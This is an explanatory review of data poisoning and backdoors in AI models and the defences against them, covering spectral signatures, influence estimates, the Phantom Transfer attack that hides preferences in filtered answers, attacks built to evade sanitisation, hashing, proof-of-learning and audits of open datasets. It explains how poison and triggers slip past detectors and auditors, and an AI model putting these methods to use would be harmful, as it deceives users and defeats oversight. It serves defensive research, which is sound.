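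A judge does better with a reliable source to check claims against. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A program extracted the medical claims from a text and looked each one up in the graph.

A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, summarises the results. Medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers by 4.8% without changing the model's scores on standard language tests. The knowledge-graph check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

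These figures are for a model's answers, not training documents. Screening a corpus this way would mean extracting claims from texts as varied as journal articles and forum posts. The check might flag a true report of a new treatment because the treatment was not in the database yet. It also works only for subjects with settled facts that someone has recorded in a database. Medicine has such databases, but no database could show whether Citroën makes better cars than Renault, the kind of opinion that Graf and colleagues planted.

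### Outliers inside a model

Instead of reading the text, a defender can examine the numbers with which a trained network represents each example. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network learns to amplify a backdoor trigger, because the trigger is such a reliable clue to the label the attacker chose. Poisoned pictures that look ordinary should therefore stand out in the network's later layers. Their method has five steps:

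1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the representation rᵢ of every example in one class.
2. Calculate the average representation of the class, r̄, and subtract it from each rᵢ.
3. Find v, the direction in which the results vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top singular vector of the matrix that has rᵢ − r̄ as its rows.
4. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
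5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the most poison the defender expects, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose each example's representation has only two numbers, nine clean examples lie close to (0, 0), and one poisoned example lies at (10, 0). The average is about (1, 0), and the examples vary most along the first axis. If each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that axis, each clean example scores about (0 − 1)² = 1, while the poisoned one scores about (10 − 1)² = 81.

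Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, where 250 poisoned pictures in a class of 5,000 were enough to create a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. The method removed most, and often all, of the poisoned pictures. After retraining, the trigger caused hardly more mistakes than it did in a network trained only on clean pictures.

They also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups:

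‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here μ_c and μ_p are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. The condition requires the averages to be at least about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 4,900σ apart when 250 documents in a billion are. Meeting the condition guarantees separation, though poison that falls short of it may still be detectable. But a tiny group adds so little to the total variation that v will probably reflect some ordinary difference between documents, such as language or topic. Web text also has no class labels, so the defender would need another way to divide a corpus into smaller groups.

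Influence estimates measure how much each training example changed the finished model. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used them on models that summarise documents. The attacks made summaries false, biased, toxic or wrong in tone. The influence of a training example z on the model's performance on a test document t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients, ∇L(t) and ∇L(z), show how training on each document would change the weights, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss with respect to each weight. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, but an approximation took less than an hour on a single GPU for a model with 400 million parameters. Thota and Nilizadeh averaged the influence of each training example over 1,000 clean documents. They then checked the most influential examples for signs of the expected attacks, such as a cheerful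 article with a hostile summary.

Across their tests, 85% to 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. But poisoned examples made up between 2.5% and 50% of the data, far more than a web corpus is likely to contain. A detector with 90% precision when 2.5% of the data is poisoned could still flag up to 0.3% of clean examples, or about three million per billion clean documents.

A backdoor would be harder to find this way. The attacks in these tests changed ordinary summaries, so their effects appeared on clean test documents. A well-made backdoor changes nothing until the trigger appears, and the defender doesn't know the trigger.

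### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

Some poisoned data contains nothing a reader could object to. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that has no apparent connection to the trait. Training a student model on number lists from a teacher model that favours owls can make the student favour owls too. The German number lists that Clarke and colleagues created rely on a similar effect. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference rarely passed between different families of models, which made the effect less useful to an attacker.

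In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed this limitation by replacing the numbers with short answers to everyday requests. They told a teacher model, such as Google's Gemma 3, to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer briefly. The model then answered requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions.

Next, they deleted every answer that hinted at the target. They used about 100 search patterns to remove answers containing words such as "British", "Parliament" and "sterling". An OpenAI model then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any that it rated as slightly favourable to the target even once. The remaining data looked as if it was meant to teach a model to give short answers. For example, when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the teacher had answered "59°".

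Finally, they fine-tuned other models on the filtered answers and asked each one 50 variants of a question about its favourite country, leader or religion. These models often named the target, even when the teacher was Gemma and the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Models trained on similar answers from a teacher without the preference almost never did.

The paper's 11 defences include a control that deletes a random 10% of the data. The others include several outlier methods, as well as a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge, each tested with and without knowledge of the attack. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after some of these defences were applied.

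| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies compared with a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

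With only 50 questions per test, differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Draganov and colleagues describe even the best reductions from rewriting and from the informed judge as marginal, but rewriting had a large effect on the preference for Reagan and none on the preference for the United Kingdom. The trained classifier eliminated only the preference for Stalin, and it was trained on examples from the attacker's own data, which a real defender would not have had.

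The detectors could find other kinds of poison. In control tests, the basic versions of the word-frequency filter and the judge flagged every example that contained a conventional trigger word. Given the codebook for another hidden-message attack, a stronger judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. Against Phantom Transfer, neither the filter nor the judge flagged more than 6% of the poison, about the same as their false positive rate on clean data.

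However, two features of the experiment made detection especially hard. The judge was the same OpenAI model that the attackers had used to clean the data, so it had already rejected most of what it could recognise. In the main tests, every example was also poisoned, so spectral signatures and similar methods, which look for an unusual minority, had no clean majority to compare it with.

The trained classifier had to decide whether an example was clean or favoured one of the four targets, and it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That advantage is nearly useless for judging a single answer, but over a thousand answers from one contributor it should be enough to show that something is wrong with the batch. The defender would still need examples of the same poison to train the classifier.

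Phantom Transfer's success depended on the share of poisoned data, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The attack therefore threatens small fine-tuning datasets much more than web corpora, because an attacker might supply a large part of the examples in a small dataset.

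The researchers also examined the finished models. They simply asked a model questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and used another model to judge it. The verdict was "something is off" in every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Petri, a program that audits a model by questioning it at length, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

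Adding a trigger made the preference harder to find. Draganov and colleagues used one Gemma model with a preference for Reagan to reword the requests, and another with a preference for Catholicism to answer them. When half the training data came from this process, the trained models named Catholicism more often if a question mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning was much less effective on these models because an auditor would have to happen to raise the right subject.

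### What a detector has to assume

Better detectors will not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can use patterns that also occur naturally. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A model trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other things as cats when they wore a hat. Every poisoned picture was a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, which might well appear in a dataset nobody had manipulated.

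An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Models trained on the original ImageNet associate tennis balls with the label "tennis ball" so strongly that adding one to a picture of something else can change the classification. In CIFAR-10, antlers have the same effect for deer. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a planted trigger from a natural pattern like these. They support this with persuasive examples rather than a formal proof. A detector that looks only at the data cannot tell whether someone added a picture to manipulate the model.

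A defender can detect manipulated data only by assuming something about the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. One common assumption is that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a large one, such as a hat. Another is that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, but they can help if they are correctly labelled. Detection using spectral signatures relies on poison forming a separate group inside the network, and other researchers have designed attacks that avoid this separation.

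The strongest guarantees come from assuming that everything a model needs to learn appears in more clean examples than the attacker can poison. A defender can then train several models on separate parts of the data and use their majority vote, which will not change if the attacker can reach only a few of the parts. But models learn many useful things from a handful of examples, so in practice this method guarantees protection only against small amounts of poison. If a language model could learn only what appears in at least 250 documents, it would learn little about most villages, rare diseases or minor software libraries.

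Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data. They define g(k) as a model's average performance on examples that have a certain pattern when exactly k other examples with it were in the training data. The strength of the pattern is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's recognition of that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. An effective backdoor has to be learnable from few examples, so each example of it should also have a large effect. If a natural pattern has a larger effect, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and the detector has no basis for flagging the planted pattern instead.

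The researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure a pattern's strength directly in one small example. Their practical detector approximates this measurement, and it worked against a range of standard image attacks. They did not test it on web text, where names, slogans and standard phrases may all be strong patterns.

Attackers who plan for a detector can also defeat it with examples that don't look natural. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five sanitisation methods, which delete unusual examples before training. One method removes examples that are far from their nearest neighbours, so the attacker places several poisoned examples close together to serve as each other's neighbours. Another removes examples that are too far from the average of their class, so the attacker searches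 for the most harmful examples within the permitted distance.

With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The earlier attacks that the researchers tried were not designed to evade any defence, and all of them failed against the same five methods. A detector's success against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who had studied it, as Dey and Islam also found for false labels.

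Koh and colleagues gave the attacker many advantages, including the clean training data and the test questions, and they attacked simple linear classifiers. Some of their attacks also use many copies of a few poisoned examples, and removing duplicates in a web pipeline would probably eliminate many of these copies. The attacker would then have to vary the copies while keeping them close together.

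Developers can avoid this contest by using a signal that doesn't depend on a document's text, such as the address it came from. Zhang and colleagues found the three trap and poison sites in Common Crawl because people had named them in public Reddit posts. Of the 2,000 responses they collected from Poison Fountain, 98% were unique, so a list of known poisoned texts would catch little of its output. A developer can instead exclude everything from its address.

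## Proving that data has not been changed

Checking whether a file is identical to a version recorded earlier is simpler than detecting malicious text, which involves guesswork. A computer can make this comparison with near certainty and little computation, even for a very large corpus. But the comparison can't establish whether the data is safe, because a change may be harmless and the recorded version may already have contained poisoned data.

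### Hashes and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces hashes of 32 bytes. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the one the dataset's maker published, the file is the same as the maker's.

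A dataset of a billion files would need a billion hashes, but a hash tree condenses them into one. Suppose a dataset has four files, A to D, and let two-digit numbers stand in for their hashes: 17, 42, 58 and 93. To combine two hashes, this toy tree adds three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeps the last two digits:

- A and B: 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which gives 45
- C and D: 3 × 58 + 7 × 93 = 825, which gives 25
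- All four: 3 × 45 + 7 × 25 = 310, which gives 10

The last number is the root, and the maker publishes it. If someone then alters one record in file C, the file's hash changes, say from 58 to 31. The hash for C and D then changes from 25 to 44, and the root changes from 10 to 43.

A user finds the change by comparing the altered copy's tree with the original's, starting at the top. The roots differ. One level down, the hash for A and B is 45 in both trees, so those files are unchanged, but the hash for C and D differs. Another level down, D's hash matches and C's does not, so C is the file that changed. In a tree of a billion files, the search takes only 30 levels.

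The maker can also prove that a file belongs to the dataset without sending the rest. For the original file C, the proof consists of D's hash (93) and the combined hash of A and B (45). Anyone can hash C, combine the result with D's hash and then with 45, and check that the final number is 10. For a dataset of a billion files, the proof is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

An intruder who can replace a dataset on a server can often also replace the hash displayed beside it. The maker can guard against this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify. A signature would also expose an imitation like the one Vechron described on Hugging Face, if users know the real maker's key and check the signature against it. The signature identifies who released the data, but an honest maker can unknowingly sign poisoned data.

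### Harmless changes and poisoned originals

Hash checks often reject harmless data. The researchers who studied expired domains had the original images from CC-3M and compared them with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. When a website recompresses its photographs, the files change even if visitors see no difference. A user who discarded every mismatch would lose 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, although the researchers had found no sign of an attack among them.

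A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it depends on roughly how a picture looks, not on its exact bytes. But an attacker can alter a picture without changing its perceptual hash, and many poisoned pictures look almost the same as the originals anyway.

The check also accepts data that was poisoned before anyone computed the first hash. If a malicious edit gets into a Wikipedia snapshot, the snapshot's hash covers the edit, and every exact copy of the snapshot passes. If an attacker had bought one of COYO-700M's expired domains before the makers computed their hashes, the hashes would have matched the attacker's images. The makers of an index dataset therefore need to compute the hashes when they first collect the images.

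### Remedies for known attacks

Index datasets have adopted hashes unevenly. After the researchers' warning, six gained SHA-256 hashes of their images: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M. LAION-5B already had hashes of each address and caption, but these would not reveal a replaced image. COYO-700M had only perceptual hashes. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had proper hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them.

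Hugging Face stores datasets in repositories managed by Git, a version-control system that identifies each version by a hash. Developers can therefore record exactly which version they used. This protects them from later changes to a dataset, but not from choosing one that was already poisoned.

For Wikipedia snapshots, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker could then no longer predict when the program would reach an article and would have to keep a malicious edit in place throughout. If volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to remove an edit and the copying took 24 hours, the share of articles protected would be about

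1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 90%

This assumes the attacker does not restore the edit from new accounts. Wikipedia could also hold back each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both remedies depend on someone noticing the edit, so they work less well for articles that few people watch and in smaller language editions.

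A provenance record helps after someone discovers an attack. A dataset bill of materials, modelled on the parts lists that some software makers supply, would name each source of a corpus, its version and hash, and the filters applied to it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) provides much of this information for a language model from the company Gensyn. The model's corpus combines four public datasets, and the paper lists the number of documents from each and the few filters the team added. If someone finds poison in one of the four, users of Open-1B can tell that it may affect them.

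### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) published guidance on AI data security with other US agencies and partners from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies ask makers of index datasets to attach a hash to every item and periodically download the data again to check for changes. Users should discard anything that fails the hash check and keep the rest in a signed database that allows additions but no unrecorded changes, so that even a resized picture becomes a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and audit all of it.

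The agencies also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data, but a supplier could truthfully certify this without ever having checked for poisoned data.

The NSA and its partners concede that web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. They recommend relying on consensus, such as trusting a picture's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This would stop someone who had bought a single expired domain, but the Pravda network's many sites could appear to confirm one another. A strict rule would also discard the many legitimate pages whose content appears nowhere else. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better infrastructure exists.

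They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. But five months later, Souly and colleagues found that clean data hardly weakens a backdoor with a rare trigger.

The UK government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, from January 2025, concentrates on records. Under the code, developers should document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection. According to the code, developers need these records because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and a developer will then need to know whether its corpus included the affected pages. ETSI, a European standards organisation, later based a standard on the code.

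A record of each page's address and the date it was copied would be especially useful if an attacker had controlled a site for a limited time. A developer who learned that someone had taken over a page about bicycle brakes for a week in March could check whether its copy dated from that week, which the address alone would not show.

### Why an intact dataset says little about a model

Hashes can show that a published corpus has not been changed, but not that it is the data used to train a model. A dishonest developer could publish a clean corpus and train on that corpus plus 250 poisoned documents. Outsiders who inspected the published corpus would not see those documents.

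Retraining the model to compare the weights is expensive, and the new weights would normally differ even if the developer was honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and over a long training run these small rounding differences lead to different weights.

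### Proof-of-learning and its failures

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers keep a log of training. The log contains copies of the model's weights from various stages, the data used between them, signatures of that data, and settings such as the model's design. A verifier picks some steps, repeats them and compares the results with the log. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a step passes if

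d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

θᵢ is the weights before the step, xᵢ is the data, g is the training procedure and θᵢ₊₁ is the logged weights after the step. d measures the distance between the logged weights and the verifier's own result. The tolerance ε has to be above zero because of the rounding differences.

A dishonest developer can exploit the tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several sets of weights may lie within the permitted distance, ε. If a developer pushed the weights by up to ε in the same direction at each of n logged steps, the total deviation could in principle approach n × ε, even though each step would pass the check.

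The log may also list the wrong data. Training on different examples can change a model's weights in almost the same way, a property that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* calls forgeability. A developer might therefore train on poisoned examples and log clean ones that have nearly the same effect.

Proof-of-learning is secure only if forging a training log takes more work than producing an honest one, according to *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Zingg and colleagues conclude that the method is too fragile to rely on, citing *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Another approach is to look for statistical traces that recently used training data leaves in a model. These traces can support a claim that the model was trained on the declared data, but they can't reliably reveal additional, undisclosed data.

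### Proving every step mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A developer could publish hashes of its training data and weights, then prove that the declared training procedure produced those weights from that data. The check needs no tolerance for small numerical differences, and the data can stay secret.

Proving each training step of a large model takes too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps. Even if each step took only 15 minutes to prove, proving them one after another would take more than two years.

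Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving less. The developer first commits to a model's weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, their prototype took 131 seconds to prove the parts of the calculation it covers. But the proof does not connect the weights to any training data, and a test without the trigger would not reveal a backdoor. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) accordingly distinguishes proofs that certify a property of training from proofs of each update.

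### Making training exactly repeatable

Donaghy and colleagues eliminated the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. Their software makes every processor add numbers in the same order and follow the same rounding rules. A starting number, called a seed, determines the order of the documents regardless of how many machines are used. A laptop can therefore repeat a step of the original training run and get a bit-for-bit identical result.

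Open-1B's developers trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 29.5 days. They published the data, the code, the weights from every hundredth step and a hash for every step. An auditor can repeat a step with the published data and compare its hash with the published one. If the developers had secretly added a document at that step, the hashes would differ.

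With all six machines in use, the repeatable software ran about five times slower than ordinary software. Open-1B also scored lower on standard tests than OLMo 2 1B, a similar-sized model from Ai2 trained on ten times as much data.

The auditors' costs are high too. Repeating all 80,957 steps would take nearly as much computation as the original training, which used about 32,000 GPU-hours, or $64,000 at $2 an hour. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers. Spot checks would not be enough, because a typical step processes about 3,500 documents, so a cheating developer could put 250 poisoned documents into a single step that the checks might miss. Souly and colleagues' results suggest, however, that the developer would need more than 250 if they were all in one step.

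A complete audit would prove that Open-1B was trained only on the published data, but not that the data is free of poison. About 80% of the corpus comes from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and the team relied on those datasets' existing quality filters, so any poison that got past the filters is probably in Open-1B's corpus.

### Checking a sample during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the overhead of verification by checking steps during training. Their system records a hash of each batch of data and a short summary of the weights before and after each update. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates and signs the results. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% when the model was split across processors. The finished record lets a verifier check whether a particular document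 was in the training data.

If a developer cheats in k updates and the system checks each one with probability p, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each training update has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance of catching a developer who slips one poisoned document into each of 250 updates is 92%. It falls to about 10% if the developer puts 25 into each of ten updates. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for amounts of poison large enough to matter, but they spread the altered data evenly through training. The system would have to check far more updates to catch concentrated poison as reliably.

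The signatures come from a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer fully controls the training software, memory and storage but can't copy, alter or imitate this program. A developer who can copy, alter or imitate it can sign a false record.

### Training inside secure hardware

Attested training moves the trusted program into a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. Zingg and colleagues describe how it works:

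1. The chip computes a hash of the training program when it starts.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
3. The program records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces.
4. Anyone can compare the signed report with the published code, data and weights.

Verification with secure hardware takes little computation because nobody has to repeat the training. Users have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the developer, and trust that nobody can break into the hardware's protected area. *Laminator* (2024) uses such hardware to issue signed statements about a model's properties, and *Atlas* (2025) extends the idea to records of a model's whole history.

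According to Zingg and colleagues, the method has so far worked only for small models and fine-tuning. Many protected environments run on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore runs the heavy calculation on an unprotected GPU and repeats a random sample of it inside the protected environment.

The hardware is improving quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described protected GPUs as unable to work together. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described a system that encrypts the links between several GPUs and lets an outsider verify the whole setup. However, the largest models train on thousands of GPUs in many machines.

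| Method | Largest demonstration | Main cost | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Small image classifiers | Storing many copies of the weights and repeating some steps | That nobody can forge a log within the tolerance |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Small image classifiers | About 15 minutes per step for VGG-11 | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Exactly repeatable training | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | About five times the training time, and as much computation again for a full audit | That auditors check every step |
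| Checks during training | 2 billion parameters, in short test runs | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | That the developer can't forge the signing program's output |
| Attested training | Small models and fine-tuning | Special hardware and encrypted links | The chip's manufacturer and its protections |

### Letting chance choose the data

A dishonest developer can also influence a model through the choice and order of its training data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that the developer first publish a hash of a large dataset in a public, dated record. A public source of random numbers, which nobody can predict or control, would then determine which documents the model trains on and in what order.

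The Open-1B team chose the seed that determines the order of the documents. Drawing the seed from a public source after the dataset was fixed would remove any suspicion about that choice, because the team could not try many seeds and keep the most harmful one.

Random selection would do less to stop planted documents. If training used a random half of the dataset, a developer who needed 250 poisoned documents in training would have to plant about 500 to have an even chance, or roughly 560 to be 99% sure. In a dataset of a billion documents, 560 are hardly easier to find than 250. Using a tenth of the dataset would raise the number to more than 2,500, but would leave most of the collected data unused.

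Zingg and colleagues present this only as a proposal and call for research on how well it would work and how much it would reduce a model's quality. Developers would also have to combine it with repeatable or attested training, because selecting documents at random does not prove that the model trained on them.

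## Whether outside inspection makes open datasets safer

The CISPA researchers could look for crawler-trap pages in FineWeb because anyone can search that corpus. Defenders of open data expect outsiders to catch more serious manipulation the same way, early enough for developers to act on it.

### What the argument has to establish

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, let developers keep their training data secret in one draft of its definition of open-source AI. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post in the organisation's forum, objected that users would then be unable to rule out backdoors or poisoned data. Another participant imagined a downloaded model that adds an advertisement to every reply. A user could delete the code responsible from open-source software and rebuild the program, but could do nothing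 about the model's advertisements without its training data.

The post conceded that businesses can use models from companies such as Meta and Mistral without seeing the data, because those companies have reputations to protect and so many users that some flaws would be found. Its greater concern was models from small, unknown developers.

When the non-profit LAION released its image list LAION-5B in 2022, it similarly argued that open release would let researchers investigate dangers that "may stay unreported or unnoticed" in closed datasets.

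These are good arguments against secrecy, but publishing the data makes models safer only if five things are true:

1. Outsiders can examine the data.
2. People with the right skills do examine it.
3. They can find manipulation that someone tried to hide, as well as content that is bad by accident.
4. Someone then repairs the dataset and the models trained on it.
5. The model was trained on the data they examined.

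### Who looks, and how soon

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began examining LAION-5B in September 2023. Another researcher had seen worrying keywords in the dataset, according to Fortune (2023). In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Thiel said this informant had been unable to get anyone to act. Users of the dataset had already told one another that it seemed to contain child abuse images, but nobody had measured the problem, partly because the law forbids most people to search for such images.

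Truffle Security, which had its own reasons to look, did a quicker check of Common Crawl. The company makes a program that finds leaked passwords and access keys, and ran it on the December 2024 archive. Leon (2025) published the results about two months later in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*.

In the third audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched DataComp CommonPool for personal information. CommonPool is an index dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images, released in April 2023. By the time of the audit two years later, people had downloaded it and its smaller versions about 2.2 million times, so a dataset can be widely used even when few people inspect it.

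| Dataset | Released | Findings published | Part examined | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | 2022 | December 2023 | The most suspicious images, and hashes from the list | 1,008 verified links to child abuse images |
| Common Crawl archive | December 2024 | February 2025 | All 2.67 billion pages | 11,908 working passwords and keys |
| DataComp CommonPool | April 2023 | June 2025 | A random 0.1% | At least 136,000 résumés and 100 million unblurred faces (estimates for the whole dataset) |

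Delay matters more for an index dataset because images that a model trained on may go offline before auditors can inspect them. Every image in CommonPool was online when its makers compiled the list in March 2023. In April 2025, 21.4% of the addresses that Hong and colleagues tried no longer returned an image. About 30% of the LAION-5B addresses that Thiel checked were dead.

Inspection can also discourage publication. Anyone can search a published corpus for copyrighted or private material and use what they find in a lawsuit. Zingg and colleagues report that developers have responded to the legal uncertainty by publishing less training data, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may add to the pressure to publish less.

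### What the auditors could recognise

Thiel could not check every image in LAION-5B. His main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture with fingerprints of known abuse images, and by default it accepts five requests a second. At that rate, 5.8 billion images would take about 37 years. As Thiel (2023) describes in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, he combined several methods to narrow the search. With the details from the interview, the procedure was roughly this:

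1. Pick the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit, and send their addresses to PhotoDNA, so that Stanford never had to download them.
2. Ask the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such images, to verify the matches.
3. Search the dataset for images whose numerical representations resemble those of the verified ones, and send these to PhotoDNA too.
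4. Use a classifier to look for abuse images that are not in any database, and ask the Canadian centre to check the likeliest.
5. Compare the hashes in the dataset with a US child protection organisation's list.

His first sample, from the informant, produced no matches. The full search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

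The confirmed images were about one in 5.8 million, slightly rarer than 250 poisoned documents in a billion, so rarity alone does not prevent inspection from finding harmful material. But Thiel succeeded largely because child protection organisations had spent years collecting fingerprints of known images, and no such collection includes newly written poisoned documents.

The search of Common Crawl used an even better test. Truffle Security's program looked for strings in the format of a password or key, then tried each one on the service it belonged to. The 11,908 that worked appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one in a thousand pages in the archive, and a single key appeared 57,029 times. Scanning the whole archive took 20 high-performance servers. Because the program counted only strings that worked, its operators did not have to sort through millions of false alarms, but no similarly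 quick test can confirm that a document is poisoned.

Hong and colleagues had to rely on human judgment to count résumés. They used software to read the text in the pictures, searched it for words such as "curriculum vitae", and then looked at the 3,634 images they could download. They found 805 legible résumés that did not describe an obviously fictitious person, and they could identify the person online for 168 of them. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, which suggests that the full dataset has about 168,000 résumés of people who can be identified online, with a likely range of 136,000 to 200,000.

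They also found credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates, along with faces that CommonPool's blurring tool had missed. A small random sample is enough to find problems this common, but if an attacker had planted 250 pictures in the full dataset, the sample would have had only a 22% chance of including any of them.

Nothing in the three audits suggests that anyone planted the material to influence a model. Web developers had left keys in their pages by mistake, and job seekers had posted their own résumés. The abuse images came from a wide range of sites, including mainstream social media, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. All of this material could harm people, but nobody had disguised it to get past an inspection of the training data.

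Outsiders have found deliberately placed material too. The CISPA team found Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl, and DFRLab found Pravda pages there, but both teams knew in advance which sites to search for. The altered ransomware files on VirusTotal are a better example of discovery from the data itself, because their shared creation time revealed them, though a careful attacker would have varied it. None of these finds was a hidden backdoor in a text corpus, so they provide little evidence of how well outsiders could detect one.

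### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Suspicious training data is easier to find after someone has seen the model misbehave, because they can search the corpus for words from the bad answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a model's answer with all of the model's training data. For Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

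The tool is fast because a program has sorted the corpus in advance. Suppose the whole corpus is "the cat sat on the mat". The program takes the text from each word to the end and puts the results in alphabetical order:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

All the places where a phrase occurs are now next to each other in the list, as in a dictionary. To find "the cat", the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. With 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 43 steps.

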